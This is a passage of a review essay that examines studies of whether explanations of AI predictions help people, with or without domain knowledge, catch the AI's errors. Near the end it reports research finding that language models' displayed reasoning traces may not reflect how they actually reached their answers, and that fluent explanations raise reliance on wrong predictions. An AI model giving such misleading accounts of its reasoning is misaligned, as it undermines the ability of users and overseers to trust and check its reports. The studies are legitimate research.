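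The study has two weaknesses as evidence on error detection. Feng and Boyd-Graber analysed how accurate players were and how early they answered, but did not report how often each group accepted a wrong guess. The two groups also played under different conditions. Experts competed against each other, with prizes for those who finished all 160 questions, whereas novices played alone and had to answer at least 20 questions and finish with a positive score. Novices may have rushed partly because they wanted to get through the task.

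### Trust and everyday use

Two further studies measured what people think of an AI's advice, which is only indirectly related to whether they catch its errors. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) report an online experiment in which chess players with more expertise put less trust in an AI that gave chess advice. They conclude that explanations are vital for experts and may be overrated for people who know little. That conclusion goes further than the finding about trust, since lower trust alone doesn't show that experts are better at telling wrong moves from right ones.

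In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Seven knew little about birds, and seven were very experienced, including some whose work involved birds. Merlin lists the species that best fit the photo or recording, with example photos and sounds of each. Users then make the final identification themselves, using the list and what they know about birds and the app.

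The app does not explain its predictions in the ways that researchers have proposed, so Kim and colleagues showed participants mock-ups of four types of explanation. Participants said they would use explanations to decide when to trust the app, to learn to identify birds without it, and to give it better photographs and recordings. They preferred explanations based on parts of the bird, which they found closest to how people reason and explain. People with a strong interest in birds wanted more explanation than others. Experts can therefore also differ from novices in interest, and someone who enjoys the subject may study an explanation that a less interested person would skip, even if both could understand it.

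The interviewees described what they would do, and the interviews did not measure how many misidentifications anyone caught. But Merlin users have more information than participants in a laboratory. They can enter the place and season, and someone who has just seen the bird knows its surroundings. Morrison and colleagues note that experienced birders use location and habitat to tell similar species apart, and that participants in their own study had only a photograph. An expert who knows that a warbler has usually left the area by November can reject the app's suggestion for that reason, whatever features the explanation cites.

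## Is knowing the domain enough for explanations to help?

Most people know enough about housing to see what is odd about a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Yet people who could see how a model priced that apartment corrected its mistake less than people who couldn't, so this knowledge was not enough for the explanation to help. Experiments on house prices, incomes and short biographies suggest that people also have to notice what is odd about a case, and that lists of influential features mostly help people who could have answered correctly on their own.

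### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants, all recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York. One group had no model. The other four had a model that used either two or eight features and was either clear, with its formula on the screen, or a black box. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the researchers adjusted the models to give the same predictions for all but one of the test apartments. Differences among the four groups with a model therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented it.

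Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the sale price after each one, and then priced 12 more. For each of these, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two were one-bedroom apartments that the model overpriced because it valued every bathroom at $350,000. One had two bathrooms and had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. The researchers invented the other, which squeezed three bathrooms into 726 square feet. The two-feature model priced it like this:

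3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

Participants saw a rounded price of $1.5 million, and those with a clear model stayed significantly closer to it than those with a black box (p = .003). On the two-bathroom apartment, participants with a clear model made larger errors than those with a black box, and those with no model made the smallest errors.

Participants may have been unsure of New York prices, so the second experiment divided all prices by ten to match typical American ones. Its 750 new participants also corrected the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment less when the model was clear.

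The formula helped people understand the model and predict its output, but this did not help them find its mistakes. In the first experiment, people who saw the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions with an average error of $132,000, compared with $206,000 for people who saw the two-feature black box.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the clear models overloaded people with information, so they paid less attention to the apartment. Another possible cause is that people's guesses of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimates. Those who could see the formula guessed that the model would predict a higher price for the odd apartment, and their own estimates may have stayed close to that guess. In the third experiment, 999 participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and clear models no longer reduced their corrections.

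The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, dropped the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a message flagging unusual apartments as possible outliers. The table shows how far the average estimate fell below the model's price for two apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

| What participants saw | 726 square feet, model's price $1.5 million | 350 square feet, model's price $1.1 million |
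|---|---|---|
| Clear model | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Black box | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Clear model and message | $230,000 | $210,000 |
| Black box and message | $230,000 | $260,000 |

Without the message, people with the clear model again corrected significantly less than people with the black box. With it, the two groups corrected about equally, and both corrected more than before. The message seems to have drawn people's attention back to the apartment.

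Once people had noticed the odd apartment, those who could see from the formula that the model added $350,000 for a third bathroom did no better than those who couldn't. People apparently needed only the list of features and their own sense of what a small apartment is worth. This is strong evidence against the idea that explanations help whenever people have the relevant knowledge.

It is less clear that overload was the cause. A two-feature formula isn't much to take in, and it may instead have made the price look better founded. A warning would weaken that effect too. In the first experiment, people with the clear two-feature model reported more confidence in its predictions than people with the eight-feature black box, but the second experiment did not repeat this result. The researchers did not record what participants looked at or thought about, so they could not test either account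 directly.

The researchers attached the message to apartments they knew the model had overpriced, but a working system would have to find unusual cases itself and would sometimes flag correct prices. People might then reject more of those too.

### Knowing something the model doesn't use

The two-feature model didn't use the number of bedrooms, which participants could see. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem, after an example in which a model accurately predicts whether people will go to the cinema in a given week. Anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction for that person, and can do so without judging the model's reasons, which may be sensible.

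In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022) gave people this kind of advantage with photographs of houses. Their model predicted house prices in southern California from the street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The 101 participants in the analysis priced 15 houses, first alone and then with the model's prediction and a range showing its uncertainty. Forty-eight of them also saw a photograph of each house, which the model never had.

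On its own, the model was off by $163,080 on average. People who had the model's help but no photograph were off by $160,095, which was not a significant improvement. People who also had the photograph were off by $148,009, significantly less than the model. With the photograph, people and the model together did better than either alone, although nobody saw an explanation of the predictions.

*Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also reports this photograph study. It distinguishes information asymmetry, where people have information that the model lacks, from capability asymmetry, where people are better at some part of the task. Judging a model's reasons is closer to capability asymmetry, because the reader and the model both have the number of bathrooms, but the reader is better at judging how much the third one is worth.

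An explanation could still help people who have extra information by showing which information the model already used. Someone who sees a large house in a photograph may raise the predicted price, even though the prediction already accounts for floor area. Hemmer and colleagues suggest that feature importance could help people check for this overlap.

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler aid, telling people which features the model lacked. Their 664 participants saw eight features of houses in Ames, Iowa. The model used five of these and lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. One group was not reminded of this, another was reminded at the start, and a third was reminded with every house.

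All three groups' estimates were closer to the sale price than the model's, by about $17,800 on average. Neither kind of reminder made people significantly more accurate than those who got no reminder. The single reminder even increased the errors of participants who had spent less time browsing homes for sale.

People who learn that a model lacks a feature still don't know how much to adjust the price for it. Heating type, for example, added almost no information beyond the other features, but less experienced participants who had received a reminder still seem to have tried to use it during practice. The practice round may also have made the reminders unnecessary, because everyone saw the true prices and had a chance to learn which features the model was missing.

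Researchers who want to know whether people can judge a model's reasons should therefore show participants only the information the model uses. Otherwise, experts may catch more errors just because they make better use of the extra information. The first two apartment experiments included this comparison, since participants with the eight-feature model saw only what the model used. The number of features did not seem to much affect how well participants corrected the model's mistakes.

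### How people decide to overrule an AI

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (2023), Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while they worked with an AI. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on nine facts such as age, occupation and working hours. The other half read short online biographies and chose which of five professions each person had.

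Participants first answered 16 cases alone, then answered the same 16 with the AI's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation showed how features contributed to the AI's prediction. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The AI was wrong on six of the 16.

Chen and colleagues found that participants drew on three kinds of intuition, one of which was about the outcome. For example, one participant believed that truck drivers who haul private goods are well paid, and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. People with strong intuitions about the outcome sometimes didn't look at the explanation.

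Participants also had intuitions about features. They compared the AI's reasons with their own beliefs, for example about whether age should count for more than education, and treated a reason they disagreed with as evidence against the prediction. This is how domain knowledge is supposed to make explanations useful.

Participants also had intuitions about the limits of AI and looked for signs that a particular prediction was unreliable, such as the AI having misjudged both of the similar cases or the features pointing about equally strongly in both directions.

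#### Why similar cases worked better

The table shows how often participants were right. The AI alone was right on 62.5% of the cases.

| | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With feature contributions | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

When the AI was wrong, people shown feature contributions did worse than they had alone, and the drop was significant on biographies. People shown similar cases as explanations did about as well as they had alone.

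Chen and colleagues think that similar cases interfered less with people's own first impressions than feature contributions did. In the biographies, feature contributions appeared as coloured highlights on the text, and one participant said they encouraged scanning for colours instead of reading. People could also learn from similar cases. One participant found out from a similar biography that an organisation had to do with teaching, and changed the answer from psychologist to teacher.

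The clearest advantage of similar cases was that they showed when the AI was unreliable. In the published counts, participants gave the right answer in 20 of the 23 decisions where the AI was wrong and had also misjudged both similar cases. In the other 55 decisions where the AI was wrong, they were right only 14 times (25%), not much better than the 16 times out of 78 (21%) with feature contributions. When the AI was right, it had never misjudged both similar cases.

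So most of the benefit seems to have come from a warning that takes very little domain knowledge to understand. This could also explain why showing similar cases was less successful in Wang and Yin's study. Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin showed only cases the model had predicted correctly, which removed the warning.

The participants who knew least gained a lot from similar cases. The five with the lowest scores were right 43.8% of the time alone, 52.5% with feature contributions and 70.0% with similar cases. Because the researchers picked these five for their low scores, they would probably have improved somewhat on a second attempt anyway. That doesn't affect the comparison between the two explanations, but the comparison is based on only 40 answers for each, of which 28 were right with similar cases and 21 with feature contributions.

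#### Objecting without rejecting

Participants sometimes accepted the AI's answer even when they disagreed with its reasons. When the explanations highlighted words in the biographies, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one ten times. In four of these cases, they had found fault with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless.

Disagreeing with an explanation could also mislead participants. When shown feature contributions, they rejected six correct predictions that matched their own earlier answers, mostly because they disputed a detail of the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature. This never happened when the explanation showed similar cases.

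The experiment had no label-only condition, so it can't show whether the feature contributions misled people or whether the AI's wrong answers alone would have done so. The participants were also unusual, as 73% often used machine learning or considered themselves experts in it. Other people might be slower to recognise signs that a prediction is unreliable.

### Easy and hard biographies

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) used the same five professions. Of its 200 participants, 103 saw only the AI's predictions and 97 also saw highlighted words. The researchers chose 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified. Each participant classified nine of them without help, then the other five with the AI's wrong predictions. This second round also included 14 biographies that the AI had classified correctly.

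The unaided answers provided a measure of difficulty. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular profession, the difficulty *d* of a biography is

*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8.

It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when all five professions are equally popular. If 80% of people choose the same profession, it is 0.25. It does not depend on whether the popular answer is correct.

The published estimates imply the following chances that a typical participant would choose the AI's wrong answer. In the first column, participants had not seen the prediction.

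| Difficulty | No AI | Label only | Label and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (below 0.25) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (0.25 to 0.5) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (above 0.5) | 51% | 74% | 77% |

Highlights reduced over-reliance on the AI when the biographies were easy, but this benefit disappeared as the biographies became harder. The interaction between highlights and difficulty was significant (p = .039). In the fitted model, highlights stop helping at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of people agree on an answer, and are slightly harmful beyond that.

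Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can verify a prediction when they could easily make the decision themselves. On hard cases, people probably have no answer of their own to compare with the prediction. A lack of domain knowledge in the ordinary sense can't easily explain the pattern, because the same people read both the easy and the hard biographies, and they presumably knew what teachers and surgeons do.

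However, the evidence for the pattern is thin. The label-only group and the group with highlights did not differ significantly at any level of difficulty. The interaction was also not significant when the researchers analysed how often people chose the correct profession (p = .118). The easy and hard levels contain only three biographies each, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not for differences between biographies other than difficulty. One or two biographies with unusually helpful highlights could therefore have produced much of the effect.

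The hard biographies may also have been impossible to judge correctly, however good the explanation. One describes a movement therapist who helps children with learning difficulties. The AI chose "psychologist", but the correct answer in the data is "teacher". Another describes someone who was a professor at Harvard for ten years. The AI chose "professor", but the correct answer is "psychologist". Both errors are plausible enough that even a well-informed reader would have good reason to accept them.

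On the easy biographies, the AI's predictions led people to make more mistakes, and highlights undid only part of that harm. The published estimates imply that people chose a wrong profession (not necessarily the one the AI predicted) about 7% of the time without AI and about 14% of the time with the prediction and highlights.

### Did people already know the answer?

These results create a problem for the claim that explanations help people with domain knowledge. People who know enough to judge the reasons for a prediction often know the answer too, so they might have rejected a wrong prediction even without the explanation.

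This may be common. In the think-aloud study, participants given feature contributions as explanations gave the right answer on 16 of the AI's errors, but in 13 of these cases they had already been right on their own. When both they and the AI had been wrong, they found the right answer in only three of 47 cases. When they were shown similar cases instead, they did so in ten of 40.

The comparison is clearest in the income task, which had only two possible answers. If the AI was wrong and a participant was also wrong on their own, they had both given the same answer. Participants changed their minds in one of 25 such instances when shown feature contributions, and in six of 21 when shown similar cases.

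An explanation can still help someone who already has the right answer by stopping them from giving it up, as the concepts may have done in Bogani and colleagues' email experiment. But this is different from using the explanation to find an error.

The usual measure of error detection combines the two. In the invented example below, an AI makes 100 wrong predictions, and people would have answered 60 of those cases correctly on their own.

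| | Rejected, of the 60 they could answer alone | Rejected, of the other 40 | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 42 | 4 | 46 |
| Explanation that protects right answers | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Explanation that reveals errors | 42 | 16 | 58 |

Both explanations raise error detection from 46% to 58%, but only the second helps people catch errors they would have made themselves. Reporting only the overall detection rate would hide this difference. The bird experiment can't show whether explanations help people catch such errors, because relative self-reliance covers only cases where people were right before they saw the AI's advice.

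#### Data that would separate the two

To find out whether people use their knowledge to judge the AI's reasons, researchers need to know whether each participant could have answered each case alone. They should also ask how confident participants are, since someone who guesses on a yes-or-no task is right half the time.

They also need a separate test of whether participants can judge the features. They could ask, for example, how much a third bathroom adds to the price of a one-bedroom apartment, or at what elevations spruce usually grows. Some people will answer such questions correctly without knowing the price of a particular apartment or the main species on a particular plot.

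Those people are the most informative to study. If researchers randomly show them either a prediction alone or a prediction with its explanation, any difference in error detection can't come from already knowing the answer. The claim about domain knowledge is well supported if the explanation helps them catch more errors without a matching rise in false alarms, and doesn't help people who can't judge the features. If the explanation helps only people who already knew the answer, it is probably just protecting them from bad advice.

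Asking for unaided answers first can change how people use the AI afterwards. Researchers could instead collect these answers from some participants before the main task and from others several weeks after it, and check whether the order matters. They would also need a group that answers every case twice without AI. People sometimes correct a mistake just by looking at a case again, and researchers would otherwise attribute those corrections to the explanations.

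The two biography experiments each collected part of these data. Chen and colleagues recorded every participant's unaided answer to every case but had no label-only group. Zhang and colleagues had a label-only group, but no participant classified the same biography both with and without the AI. Neither experiment separately tested which features participants could judge.

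## Can an explanation or a short lesson supply the missing knowledge?

People who lack domain knowledge may be able to get it when they need it. In one lending experiment, lay investors followed wrong advice less often when they saw a few facts about lending next to the AI's prediction. Researchers can also choose a kind of explanation that anyone can check. On mazes and many factual questions, people need almost no knowledge of the subject, because they can trace a path or read a passage.

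### Lending facts for lay investors

In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, Dikmen and Burns (2022) had non-experts invest in a simulated peer-to-peer lending market, where people lend money to strangers online and lose money if the borrower doesn't repay. An AI assistant advised them, and some participants also had access to domain knowledge that expert decision makers had identified. Compared with participants without this knowledge, they relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and reported less trust in it, but their overall investing performance was no better.

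Dikmen's doctoral thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes either the same experiment or a very similar one. Its 60 participants were given the experts' knowledge on a separate display, given it within the assistant, or not given it. Again, those who had the knowledge relied less on wrong advice. But the thesis reports that they also performed better, and that the knowledge had little effect on what they thought of the AI. The effects on performance and trust are therefore uncertain. Each group had only about 20 investors, and returns depend partly on which borrowers happen to default.

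Giving people knowledge provides better evidence of its effect than comparing experts with novices, because experts and novices also differ in interest and confidence. If the researchers assigned the lending facts at random, as experimenters normally do, the groups should have been otherwise alike. The facts would then explain why one group resisted wrong advice better, unless the extra display itself suggested to people that they shouldn't trust the assistant. Researchers could test this by showing the comparison group an equally long display of facts unrelated to repayment.

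The knowledge could help people catch errors even if their overall performance did not change. Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time, and people without the knowledge reject 30% of its wrong advice and 10% of its right advice. They make 78% of their decisions correctly. If the knowledge raises these rates to 50% and 15%, people catch many more errors, but their accuracy is still 78%. A large rise in general suspicion would have lowered accuracy, so unchanged accuracy fits better with some real ability to tell wrong advice from right.

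Both accounts describe varying who was given the facts, but not who saw an explanation. Participants may have used the facts to judge the loans directly, without thinking about the assistant's reasons. To find out whether knowledge makes explanations more useful, researchers would have to give the facts to half of the people who see explanations and half of those who don't.

### A lesson about AI on a mushroom hunt

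In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) asked 410 people to pick edible mushrooms and leave poisonous ones on a virtual mushroom hunt. An app classified each mushroom from a picture. The researchers created four groups by independently varying whether people saw explanations, which combined image highlights with similar examples, and whether they received a short lesson on how the AI worked.

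People who saw explanations made better decisions and trusted the app more appropriately. The lesson had no detectable effect on performance. With about 205 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, so the lesson probably did not help much. But the lesson was about AI. A lesson on mushrooms might have taught people, for instance, that the death cap has white gills and a sac at the base of its stem.

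Leichtmann and colleagues found no effect of participants' prior mushroom knowledge on performance. This counts somewhat against the claim that people need domain knowledge, especially as the explanations improved decisions among people who were probably not mushroom experts. However, if hardly anyone in the sample knew much about mushrooms, there was little variation in knowledge from which to detect an effect. The claim is also about whether explanations help knowledgeable people more, which is harder to detect than whether knowledgeable people do better overall, because the standard error is about twice as large. The explanations could also have improved decisions mostly by leading people to accept more of the app's correct classifications, rather than to reject more of its wrong ones.

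Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, repeated the mushroom hunt at a public art festival. Explanations again improved decisions, this time without significantly affecting trust. Lay mushroom pickers may have benefited because they could compare the mushroom with the examples by eye.

### Mazes that anyone can check

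In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) chose a task that needs no domain knowledge. Participants looked for which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit, and some groups also saw its route as a highlighted line, which ran through a wall whenever the exit was wrong. In most of the studies, the AI was right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies.

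The five studies had 731 participants in total, who practised with feedback and then worked without it. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). The table shows how much more often people accepted wrong predictions in the first condition named than in the second. The estimates are almost certainly in log odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes.

| Comparison | Mazes | Difference in over-reliance | 95% interval |
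|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only, against highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Prediction only, against highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Prediction only, against highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions, against highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions, against highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
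| Bonus of 1 cent, against 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

On hard mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were about 5.7 times higher without the highlighted path. For example, if people accepted 50% of wrong exits without the path, they would accept 15% with it. Final decisions on hard mazes also became more accurate with the path. The fourth study, in which 114 people worked for bonuses, found an even larger effect (2.47). So explanations can help people without domain knowledge catch errors, at least when the explanation is a route through a maze.

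Readers had to trace each step of the written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) on the maze by eye. People given these directions did no better than people who saw only the prediction. This comparison is a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers recruited the people with written directions separately and compared them with the highlighted-path group from the first study.

#### Is checking worth the effort?

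Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by how people weigh effort against benefits. People can accept the AI's answer, which takes almost no effort but lets errors through, or they can solve the maze themselves or check the AI's route. Checking a highlighted path saves little effort on an easy maze, because people can solve it almost as quickly, but it saves a lot on a hard one. Written directions take so much effort to follow that many people don't bother.

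We can put this account as a rough formula. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *h* the share of errors that a check exposes, *b* the value of avoiding an error and *c* the cost of checking. Checking pays when

*e* × *h* × *b* > *c*.

In the mazes, *e* was about 20%, and *h* was 100% because a careful check exposed every error. Each check was therefore worth about 10 cents when the bonus was 50 cents, and 0.2 cents when the bonus was 1 cent. At the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, people earn 10 cents in half a minute and 0.2 cents in less than a second. Yet multiplying the bonus by 50 reduced the odds of over-reliance only by a factor of about 2.5. People evidently had other reasons to check, and some said they enjoyed the mazes.

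The fifth study measured how much people valued the explanations. Its 76 participants chose between earning 100 credits with only a prediction and earning fewer, starting at 50, with an explanation as well. The next offer was lower if they took the explanation and higher if they refused it. After five choices, participants were willing to give up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. But 100 credits were worth only 10 cents on medium mazes.

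The formula also shows how a lack of effort differs from a lack of knowledge. Paying people more, or making an explanation quicker to read, gives them a reason to check but doesn't raise *h*. A lay reader who studies the elevation of a forest plot for an hour still can't tell whether spruce grows there. A bonus will help only if it leads the reader to go and find out.

#### How far the mazes go

The evidence that explanations help on hard mazes is stronger than the evidence that they help more on hard mazes than on easy ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that the highlighted path made no difference on easy mazes, but the interval in the table is very wide. It is compatible with the path cutting the odds of over-reliance to almost a ninth or multiplying them by more than five. The effect is 1.58 larger on hard mazes than on easy ones, with a standard error of roughly 1.1, so the difference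 could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with biographies, where highlighted words helped only on easy cases. People can follow a path shown through a maze they couldn't solve themselves, but highlighted words in a biography don't give them a similar path to follow.

The third study tested an extreme form of this idea by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this accepted no wrong exits, but that covers only about 45 decisions. The result is also weak evidence about human checking, because a program that can tell where to change the colour could reject the route without asking anyone.

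Vasconcelos and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, so that a wrong answer always came with a visibly broken path and a right answer never did. They acknowledge that ordinary explanations, such as highlighted patches of an image, don't give such complete information, and that they did not study how expertise affects over-reliance. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several forms of explanation in a version of the research game Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. The explanations helped people finish sooner but did not reduce their tendency to follow wrong advice, and sometimes increased it. Explanations can therefore fail to help people catch wrong advice even in a game with simple rules.

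### What a broken path proves

*In Search of Verifiability* describes a version of the maze task in which the AI says whether a maze has any valid path from entrance to exit. As with the coloured network, a valid path proves that the answer is yes, but a broken one doesn't prove that it is no. If the AI answers no, it has no path to show, so the person has to search the maze or trust the answer.

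In the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a broken path always meant that the exit was wrong, and participants could learn this during practice. A real system might name the right exit but draw a bad route to it, so someone who rejected every broken path would sometimes reject a correct answer. Even when the AI's exit is wrong, the person who rejects it must still find the right one among the other three, which takes time in a maze of 50 by 50 squares.

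A small change to the question can make the same explanation useless. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that must pick which of three exits has the shortest path from the start, and draws a path to that exit as its explanation. Anyone can see that the path is valid, but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld expect that this explanation would not lead to complementary performance, but that drawing the shortest paths to all three exits would. They also expect that, in the original task, a line covering 90% of a path would still help, since people could easily complete it.

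*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* gives a different reason for leaving something out of an explanation, which is that people who have to fill in a gap may think harder about the AI's suggestion. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance in its experiments, in which 264 people looked for shortest paths in networks and 210 corrected spelling and grammar.

### Answers with a source

Suppose someone asks an AI where Albert Einstein was born, and it answers "Ulm" and quotes an encyclopedia passage that says so. A person who knows nothing about physicists or German towns can confirm the answer by reading one sentence. Fok and Weld use this example to show that highlighted text can be enough to confirm an answer, although in a film review it is not. Their table of earlier experiments includes two tasks of this kind, Quizbowl and answering questions from Wikipedia. On both, people working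 with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone.

The same passage says that the family moved to Munich in 1880. If the AI had answered "Munich" and quoted that sentence, the quoted fact would be true but the answer would be wrong. A careful reader would catch the error just by reading the sentence, which is about a move, not a birth. People can still misread a passage, as three Quizbowl experts probably did when they rejected Copernicus.

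This works only if the source is reliable, and judging that can take knowledge of the subject. A historian may know that a biography is full of mistakes, while a lay reader knows only its title. Documents that support a fact-check have the same weakness. A passage that fails to support an answer also doesn't settle whether the answer is right, because the AI may have quoted the wrong page.

### Whether a fact is there, and whether it matters

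A cited reason can be bad because the fact isn't there or because the fact doesn't support the answer. People can often see that a fact is missing just by looking, but they usually need to know something about the subject to judge whether a fact supports the answer. The table applies both checks to several kinds of reason.

| Reason given | Is the fact there? | Does it support the answer? |
|---|---|---|
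| A path leads to this exit | Trace the line | Follows from the rules of a maze |
| A passage names Ulm as the birthplace | Read the passage | Ordinary reading, if the source is reliable |
| The sparrow has a striped chest | Look at the photograph | Takes a fact about sparrows |
| The plot lies at a low elevation | Given in the data | Takes a fact about where trees grow |
| The scan shows a tumour | Takes medical training | Takes medical training |

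People can't always check that a fact is present just by looking. For example, most people can't find a tumour on a scan, and whether an email has an operational tone is open to interpretation.

How people can catch a model's errors depends on how the model goes wrong. A model that works from photographs can misread them, and the sparrow model's errors all began with a misread feature. A model that works from a table usually receives its features from a record, so facts such as elevation or the number of earlier offences are normally correct, and checking them will reveal almost nothing. If the model gives elevation the wrong weight, only someone with some idea of where trees grow can notice the mistake. This is probably a large part of why domain knowledge seems so important on tasks like predicting forest cover.

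Records can be wrong too, and the person they describe may be the best one to notice. The FCA (2025), Britain's financial regulator, ran an online experiment to find out which kinds of explanation help consumers spot mistakes in credit decisions. It tested errors from incorrect data separately from errors in the algorithm's decision logic. An applicant can recognise a wrong salary without knowing anything about lending, but needs some idea of what predicts repayment to object that the algorithm gives too much weight to a recent change of address.

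People don't always make the checks they could. Participants left most of the misread sparrow features uncorrected, although the interface had taught them what to look for. Comparing six features with every photograph takes effort, and most of the features were right.

People may also be able to catch an inconsistent system. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), an interview on lending research, reports that evaluators added value mainly when they overrode the algorithm after detecting what the researchers call "self-contradiction". Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Noticing that two signals conflict can take less knowledge than deciding which is right, although lending experience may have helped these evaluators see the conflict.

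### When the AI is the teacher

Some people could learn which features matter from the AI's own explanations. Chang, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me*, tried to turn a bird classifier into a field guide. They found the parts of each photograph that the classifier used to tell species apart, then removed those that lay people already mention when describing a bird. The remaining parts should show novices where to look.

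Fifty participants of varied skill tried to pick, from five photographs, the one that showed the same species as a given bird. They then retried the cases they had got wrong, this time with the important regions highlighted, and corrected 53.39% of 2,407 mistakes. Guessing would have corrected about 20%, although people might have corrected some mistakes just by looking again. The highlights seem to have taught them something useful about birds. But the participants matched photographs rather than deciding whether to accept a species the AI had named, so the result doesn't show that they could have caught the AI's errors.

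*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) summarises an older accounting experiment in which novices practised with either an expert system (a program that probably applied accounting rules) or an aid that was not automated. Those who used the non-automated aid scored higher on a later knowledge test, even compared with people who had seen the expert system's explanations. But those who used the expert system were better at applying what they had learned to a new situation.

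People who learn from an AI which features matter will also learn its mistakes. Suppose most of the spruce plots in a model's training data happened to lie near roads, and the model came to treat being near a road as a sign of spruce. A novice who studied its explanations would learn the same rule, so when the model later called a roadside pine plot spruce, the reason would look sensible to them. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, found that people who saw how an AI weighed information changed their own weighting to match. They changed some beliefs more than others, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

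A rule learned from a model can still help people catch the model's other errors. Someone who has learned from a model that a striped chest suggests a Savannah sparrow can notice when the model has overlooked the stripes. But people need evidence from another source, such as a forester, a field guide or cases with known outcomes, to find out that the rule itself is wrong. The lending facts could provide such evidence even when they appeared inside the AI assistant, because they came from experts, not the model.

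## Does the same condition hold for explanations written by language models?

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which gives readers more to judge than a list of features does. In recent experiments, these explanations often led people to accept more of the AI's right answers but seldom helped them reject many more of the wrong ones. Few of the experiments varied participants' domain knowledge, so the results are mostly indirect evidence on whether readers need it.

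### What changes when the explanation is prose

A feature-based explanation describes how the model uses the data, but a written one can also add facts that the reader lacks. In an invented example from the forest task, a model predicts spruce, and its written explanation includes the plot's elevation, 2,400 metres, and the claim that spruce in this forest rarely grows so low. If this information is correct, a lay reader now has the knowledge they need to question the prediction. Chen and colleagues' proof that explanations can't reveal errors to people without relevant intuitions doesn't rule this out, because it covers only explanations derived from the model's workings.

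But the same model could just as easily write that spruce thrives at 2,400 metres. A reader who knows nothing about trees would then have to judge that claim, and would be no better off than without the explanation.

A written explanation also may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Some models write out a long reasoning trace before they answer, and many people take this for a record of the model's thinking. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research showing that models don't always follow the reasoning they display, and that a model can reach a right answer after a meaningless trace. An error in the trace therefore doesn't reliably indicate that the answer is wrong.

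A language model can write equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's predictions when they saw explanations written by a language model, but their decisions were no more accurate on average. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as their reliance on right ones, and sometimes more.

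### Readers who can follow the science but not solve the problem

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who would depend on the explanation. People who can solve a problem may ignore the explanation, and people who know no science can't follow any explanation of a physics problem. The researchers therefore recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. These participants could follow much of the reasoning but rarely solve the problems themselves, so differences between the groups should come mainly from the explanations.

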